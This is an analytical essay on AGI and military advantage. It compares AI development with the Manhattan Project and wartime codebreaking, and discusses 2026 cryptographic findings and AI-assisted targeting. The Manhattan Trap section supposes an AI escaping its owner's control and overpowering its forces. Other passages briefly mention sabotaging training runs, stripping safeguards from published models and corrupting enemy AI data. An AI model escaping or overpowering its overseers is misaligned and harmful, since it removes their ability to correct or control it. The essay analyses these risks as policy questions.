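In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of the military prediction but think it makes a national project dangerous. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They describe two levels of advantage, the lower of which is "subnuclear dominance", where a country could subdue its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly"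 could remove that threat too, for instance by finding every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher.

Rivals would have reason to stop such a project, because its success would put them at the winner's mercy and a loss of control over the AI would endanger everyone. They could corrupt a training run by hacking, or physically attack the data centre. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Groves had little to fear from such sabotage, because Germany could not bomb Tennessee and its leaders didn't know what the plants there were making.

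One possible reply comes from their own historical examples. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, although it had the means to attack and knew what its rivals were trying to build.

Hacking is less risky than bombing, so rivals may well try it. But mutual assured destruction worked because each side was sure the other could retaliate. A saboteur, by contrast, has to find the right project in time, and Pruet and colleagues warned that outsiders might see almost nothing of important work inside a small data centre. Sabotage could delay a project without being reliable enough to deter anyone from starting one.

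### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They discuss artificial superintelligence because the case for racing is clearest there. The case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Three dangers follow:

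1. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might start a war to stop it.
2. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's, if the owner lost control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved very fast, because otherwise rivals would keep up. Fast improvement is also when control is hardest, and a race leaves less time to work on it.
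3. If the owner kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home, probably too much for a democracy to survive.

They conclude that a race would be a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is in how a state ranks two of the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst:

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 4 |
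| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it does better by racing only if its rival races too. If the payoff numbers measured actual value, holding back would be the better choice only when the state thought its rival more likely than not to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman therefore want an agreement that lets each side check on the other.

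The argument depends on states preferring mutual restraint to winning alone. A government confident that it could control the system and avoid a war might prefer winning, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they give such a government little reason to reconsider.

Checking would also be harder than they suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but in 2026 the companies closest to building one are selling their models to the public. The same data centre can run models for customers one month and help train a new one the next.

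Their argument is more persuasive against Aschenbrenner than against people who expect a modest advantage. If AI improves armed forces gradually, as Ding and Dafoe expect, rivals have less reason to start a war over AI, but being first is also worth less.

### Apollo instead

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organization RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept a huge national programme but prefer a model other than the Manhattan Project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), they argue that the project had one use, while AGI would have many. They call the view of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. Like Ding, they expect the benefits to go to the country that uses AI most widely, which they think will happen only if people trust it.

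Secrecy would damage that trust. Their example is American nuclear power, which they say has killed 11 people in 70 years but lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb. China might also win a contest between crash programmes, because it is good at building power stations and data centres. They cite Chinese plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. Apollo was a public, civilian programme that trained engineers and developed technology that other industries could use.

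Aschenbrenner answers part of this by pointing out that secret military work has often led to civilian products. Boeing, for example, used what it had learned from its bombers to build the 707 airliner. An open programme would also make theft easier, although Chessen and Martell want to protect the models themselves.

Apollo is a strange model for spreading a technology, because it had one customer and one goal, and nobody went back to the Moon for decades after the last landing in 1972. Chessen and Martell's practical proposals are sensible, but they resemble farm policy more than Apollo. The proposals include AI education, public data and local offices to help small businesses, which Chessen and Martell compare to the offices that advise American farmers.

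### A race against nobody

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield warns that the belief in a race may be mistaken. He points out that the scientists who pushed for the bomb thought they were racing Germany, which had no serious programme. He gives three reasons why Germany decided against one: the bomb would have come too late, other weapons needed the materials and workers, and Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The third reason is the least certain, since it comes largely from Albert Speer's memoirs.

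Belfield's other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans, including the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 new intelligence showed that it had only a handful.

The best reply is that the Americans couldn't have known about Germany in 1942, and losing a real race to Hitler would have been much worse than running an imaginary one. The evidence of competition is also better now, because Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can test.

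Those models are evidence that Chinese companies are competing to build good AI, but not that the Chinese government is running a secret crash programme to get AGI first, which is what would justify an American one. The distinction matters because a government that starts a race by mistake may not stop when it finds out. The Manhattan Project carried on after its leaders learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

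### Private control

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because a few people make enormous decisions about both technologies. Only the president can order an American nuclear attack. The heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release their models, which other people may then use to do serious harm. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, so there is no established system for controlling the release of a model. Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with the dangers.

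The Manhattan Project also relied on private companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide, which Roosevelt brought in because the government lacked the skills to do the work itself, as Poneman (2024) notes in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. But DuPont built Hanford for the government, in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar. The South China Morning Post describes the government as having gone from owner to tenant, because under Genesis it depends on technology that companies own.

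Aschenbrenner cites private control of AGI as a reason for a government project, asking readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. His conclusion doesn't automatically follow, because the government would find it difficult to take over. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025).

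In a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) writes that AI grew out of search engines and online advertising, and that its leaders are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. When they warn about AI's dangers and ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to protect their market position. He also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, and that the danger to civilization came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

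*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) adds that cancelling the Manhattan Project wouldn't have crashed the stock market. Investors' money is a reason to expect AI companies to keep going. But the Manhattan Project had no shareholders and still continued after its original purpose was gone, so public ownership doesn't guarantee that a project will stop.

These objections are strong reasons to doubt that AI development works like the Manhattan Project. They are much weaker as objections to the military prediction, because a privately built system could still give its country's armed forces an advantage.

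### The two efforts compared

| | Manhattan Project | Work towards AGI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End product | A bomb that a B-29 could carry | No agreed definition, and many useful products along the way |
| Scarce materials | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity |
| Secrecy | Hidden from Congress and most of its own workers | Models on public sale, many methods secret |
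| Spending | 0.4% of national output in the most expensive year | Several times that share, mostly private |
| Main customer | The US Army | Businesses and the public |
| Copying | Four years, with help from spies | Possibly days, if someone steals the weights |

Groves could promise a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 because he knew what he was trying to make. Nobody can give a similar date for AGI, partly because people disagree about what would count. An AGI project might claim success too early, or keep spending because it has no agreed end point.

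Chessen and Martell calculate that 0.4 per cent of American output is about $100 billion a year today. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year. Some of this is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but the total is roughly a hundred times what federal agencies and private partners have together committed to Genesis. One reason to put the bomb under government control was that no company would have paid for Oak Ridge, but AI companies do not need government money.

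They also have other customers. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments simply buy electricity, steel and computers, even though their armed forces depend completely on them. One reader commented on the article that electricity has nothing like model weights, which an enemy could steal. The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to help guard the weights, but it could do that without running the research.

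The comparison is closer when it comes to scarce materials. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could control AI by controlling chips, as they controlled the bomb by controlling uranium. Chips and uranium are both hard to produce and come from few places. But a bomb uses up its uranium, while the same chips can train one model after another and then run them. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods, which makes them harder to track.

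The comparison is weakest on how easily the technology can be copied, and this weakness matters most for the military prediction. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb and still needed four years, mainly to find uranium and build factories. A country that stole the weights of an AI model would need only enough chips to run it. If a company published the weights, nobody could take them back, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that people can remove a published model's safeguards cheaply. The Bulletin also points out that a nuclear weapon needs a missile or aircraft to deliver it, which governments can also control.

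A country that stole the leading country's AI model wouldn't necessarily catch up. If the leader had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies, and it might soon have a better model. The leader could try to stay ahead by outproducing its rival, as the United States did after 1949. But it would have to keep each new model from being stolen, whereas the United States could lose a bomb design and still have a larger stockpile.

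## Codebreaking as a model for AGI, and the evidence of 2026

Bletchley Park mainly produced text. An admiral could use a decrypt with the ships and sailors he already had, as long as he had reason to believe it. The atomic bomb, by contrast, could not have been built without the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. An AGI would resemble Bletchley in this respect, because it would also mostly produce text, such as translations, plans, computer programs and proofs.

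The codebreakers' staffing is another reason to prefer codebreaking as a model for AGI. A few people had the decisive ideas about Enigma, but Bletchley needed thousands more, and much of their work was sorting, translating and indexing. By definition, an AGI could do most of that. It might also have read the thousands of Japanese naval messages that the US Navy left unread before Pearl Harbor. But it couldn't have replaced the aerials that intercepted messages at Chicksands or the aircraft that attacked convoys from Malta.

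But Ultra stayed valuable for years partly because Germany never found out about it and kept using Enigma. The most important AI codebreaking results so far became public within months, and users were already replacing the affected systems.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Most encrypted connections on the internet begin with a public-key system, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two common systems, the easy direction is multiplication, such as 61 × 53 = 3,233. Finding the two factors from 3,233 takes longer, and nobody has published a practical way to do it for numbers of several hundred digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common system, uses a different calculation. A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations,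 so governments had already begun moving to "post-quantum" systems based on other problems.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies, which had told the government first, saw no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

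Three days earlier, on 2 December, three American agencies, including the NSA, had said publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum systems.

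Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the news the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

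Nobody has said officially which systems are affected or how badly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves faster than anyone had thought. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

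To a cryptographer, a system can be broken and still be unreadable in practice. The best published attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of 2²⁵⁶. Suppose a codebreaker has a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second:

| Steps needed | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

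An attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a historic result in mathematics but useless to an intelligence agency, whereas a rich state could use one needing 2⁸⁰ steps to read a few chosen messages. The public statements are compatible with either, though Whitehouse's remark about national security hints at an attack that a state could eventually use.

### How the findings differ from Ultra

| | Ultra | The weaknesses of 2026 |
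|---|---|---|
| Who found the way in | Polish mathematicians, whose results Britain then used | Two American companies, separately |
| Whose messages were at risk | Those of Germany and its partners | Nearly everyone's, including the finders' own |
| When the public learned | 1974 | Probably within months |
| What the users did | Kept trusting Enigma | Sped up a switch they had already begun |

Britain could read Enigma for years without exposing its own messages, so it had good reason to keep quiet. But American banks and companies use the same public algorithms as everyone else. If the United States had kept quiet about the weaknesses, they would have stayed exposed to anyone else who found them.

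The government compromised by announcing the problem without naming the algorithms. This had drawbacks too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which the price of bitcoin plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger.

Soghoian points out that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it had an advantage much like Ultra until the AI companies found them too. In that case AI would have helped end a codebreaking advantage rather than create one.

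Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies haven't said whether they found the same ones, and two American AI companies have more in common with each other than with a foreign laboratory. But secrecy looks much harder to maintain than in the 1930s, when the leading British expert on Enigma was stuck until the Poles told him in July 1939 how the entry wiring was connected.

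The US government is trying to maintain it anyway. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI codebreaking research at the NSA's request. The agency has proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any important findings. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

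One of the sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese companies kept working, the pause has cut the American lead in this field by about two-thirds. Soghoian's argument is persuasive if the aim is to keep an advantage for years. A few months of secrecy could still be worthwhile if people used the time to replace the weak systems.

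A weakness can remain for years after a public warning. An executive order of June 2026 gives US federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace the digital signatures on them, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and its cyber security agency, the NCSC, responded to the American warning by urging organizations to meet that deadline. Around 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, but some equipment needs new hardware. A state with a practical attack might therefore have about four years to use it against the targets that are slowest to upgrade, roughly as long as the American atomic monopoly lasted.

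It could also read old messages. In an announcement quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. New encryption can't protect messages they have already recorded. Old messages can expose a spy, as decrypts of wartime Soviet traffic exposed Klaus Fuchs, but commanders can rarely use them to locate the enemy.

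Codebreakers also gained more from each Enigma key they broke. One key let them read all the messages on a network for a day. Web browsers normally agree on a new key for every connection, so an attack requiring a lot of computing might reveal only one conversation. Forging digital signatures could be more useful to an attacker, who could then disguise malicious software as an update from a trusted company.

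The December findings suggest that AI can now help with the kind of work that Marian Rejewski and William Tutte did. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the findings in a military operation.

### Five thousand targets a day

American forces have used AI in a war, however, and the results are partly public. They find targets with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-video programme that Horowitz thought comparatively easy to adopt. According to an official cited by Steckler, the military once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, which recognizes objects in images, raised this to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude, which simplified the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

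In the first 38 days of the war with Iran in 2026, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. The staff presumably rejected some of the 5,000 or had already looked at them. Even so, the military could apparently process far more targets than it could hit, so processing them faster would have made little difference.

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes but didn't bring strategic success or change how America fights. He compares the number of targets hit with the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of progress.

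This partly repeats the wartime pattern. In early 1942 Bletchley was decrypting more and more Italian shipping messages, but the decrypts were of very little use because Malta had lost its striking force. On Crete, too, a garrison with excellent intelligence lost the island. But the British lacked aircraft in both places, whereas in Iran the Americans had plenty and hit thousands of targets, but still didn't get what they wanted.

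A better explanation may be that the most important decrypts pointed to a few things the enemy couldn't replace. Rommel needed particular tankers to arrive, and Japan had only four carriers at Midway. A list of 5,000 targets is much less useful if destroying them doesn't force the enemy to give way. Weisiger makes a related point about Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had enough military strength but still failed to impose the governments it wanted.

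The war in Iran is weak evidence about AGI, because Maven does a narrow job that did not include predicting whether the bombing would work. It is better evidence about integration, where it supports both sides of the argument. Adding Claude increased the number of targets fivefold without the military creating a new kind of unit. But the military had been developing Maven since 2017, so it already had the data connections and trained operators that adding Claude required.

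### Why good information may not be enough

Richard Danzig thinks the effect of AI on armed forces depends mostly on how well they assimilate it. Another expert who spoke to Pruet and colleagues said the problem was "a visceral belief gap" rather than an information gap. Admiral Robert Theobald had that problem in 1942, when he mistook good intelligence about the Aleutians for a Japanese trick.

Steckler gives an extreme example of how slowly the US Army changes. It began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and, after trials, a false start and intervention by Congress, settled on one in 2025. He argues that if a fitness test takes twelve years, changing how the military fights will be harder still. His example is a good reason to expect slow force transformation, but it is little evidence about a tool for one headquarters, because only a few people need to read a decrypt, while every soldier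 has to take the fitness test.

Codebreaking results can also be unusually easy to trust, because a complete success is easy to check. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, that runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the system. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code and see that it recovers keys and forges signatures. The company's other result, a faster attack on a reduced form of the common cipher AES, was much harder to verify. An AGI's advice to move a fleet would be even harder to verify, because an admiral can't run it like code to see whether it is right.

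Weisiger's main objection is that opponents adapt. In war each side tries to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist will often lose. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern route, and the U-boats can wait on only one of them. If the U-boats' commander chooses by tossing a coin, even the cleverest planner will meet them half the time. But a planner who has read the commander's orders can avoid them every time.

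This part of Weisiger's argument therefore doesn't apply to codebreaking. An AGI could gain much more by discovering what an opponent has decided than by reasoning about what he will do, but the advantage lasts only until the opponent suspects something. Karl Dönitz adapted, but he blamed radar and kept using Enigma. A modern commander who has seen the December warnings would have less excuse for making the same mistake.

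Opponents can also adapt by using simpler technology or by deceiving AI systems. In Ukraine, Steckler notes, many pilots now control their drones through fibre-optic cables, which the enemy can't jam. Similarly, the German army in France was safe from Ultra as long as it used landlines. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt the data that enemy AI relies on.

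If thinking becomes abundant, factories and tests are likely to become the main limits. Weisiger expects that forces using AGI would lose equipment quickly in a major war, so they could fight only as fast as industry replaced it. Steckler finds that the United States would need a huge increase in manufacturing to produce autonomous drones in large numbers, and would have to replace Chinese parts that don't yet have substitutes. The Polish codebreakers had a similar problem in 1938, when they understood the new rotors but couldn't make enough machines and perforated sheets.

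Tests also take time, and better reasoning can't eliminate all of it. American submarine officers had to fire torpedoes through a net to prove that the torpedoes ran too deep. Some plans can't be fully tested. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, partly because a government could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. The rival could also use decoys and move its weapons at random.

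### Could AGI speed up its own integration?

The best reply to this is that AGI might remove the delays itself. In 1940 Britain couldn't use the Enigma decrypts from Norway and France because it lacked people who could interpret them and secure communications. An AGI could do much of the interpreting. It could explain an unknown abbreviation by searching every earlier message, write each commander a summary for his sector and answer his questions at any hour. It could also write the software that connects a new source to an old command system. Claude's effect on Maven is a modest example, since the gain came from simplifying the operators' work.

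Secure communications are different because they depend on equipment and on people following rules. More than a year passed between the first wartime breaks into Enigma and Ultra's first contribution to a British success. An AGI might have cut that to a few months, but probably not to days, because commanders also had to learn from experience that the reports were reliable.

AGI might also design weapons that existing forces could use with little change, as drones in Ukraine suggest. One company sells a $300 AI guidance module that fits on an ordinary drone. Steckler cites a 2025 report that found such aids raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. To get 100 drones to their targets, a unit would need about 670 at a success rate of 15 per cent, but only about 130 at 75 per cent. It would keep the same pilots and methods. These are gains in individual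 attacks, though, and the strikes are still not very precise.

Pruet and colleagues imagine a much larger effect, in which by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines go ten times faster. The next ten years would bring a century of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which are supposed to carry nuclear missiles for decades without being found. Before the last submarine went on its first patrol, detection technology would be fifty years beyond what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's working life.

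Navies might be able to put the new sensors on ships and aircraft they already had, as the Allies did with ten-centimetre radar in 1943. This would give them a far greater advantage than listing targets faster, without requiring them to transform their forces. But the tenfold increase is an assumption, not a forecast. Even if AI produced the theories ten times faster, navies would still have to test the sensors at sea, and factories would have to build them.

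The reply is strongest for staff work and software, where some evidence already supports it. It is weaker for anything that needs a production line, and it is unclear whether it holds for doctrine. An AGI could write a manual in an afternoon, but the Pentomic Army's weaknesses became obvious only when real units tried to follow its manuals.

### What evidence would help

Sceptics would have a stronger case if laboratories outside the United States found the December weaknesses within a year, and if most important systems changed over before anyone could read much. Another campaign like the one in Iran, with many more targets and no better result, would also strengthen their case. So would a series of AI weapons that worked well for a few months and then failed because the enemy found a cheap defence.

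The best evidence on the other side would be a case of AI giving an ordinary headquarters information that changed a campaign within weeks, as the decrypts before Midway did. It would also help to know how long armed forces take to start using each new model. If that time falls from years to weeks for many kinds of unit, not only targeting staffs, AGI is probably speeding up integration. An AI-designed weapon that existing factories could build in quantity within a year would be just as important.

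Evidence that a bombing campaign has failed is more likely to become public than evidence that codebreaking has succeeded. Anyone can see the failure, but a government that is reading its enemy's messages has every reason to hide it, as Britain did until 1974.
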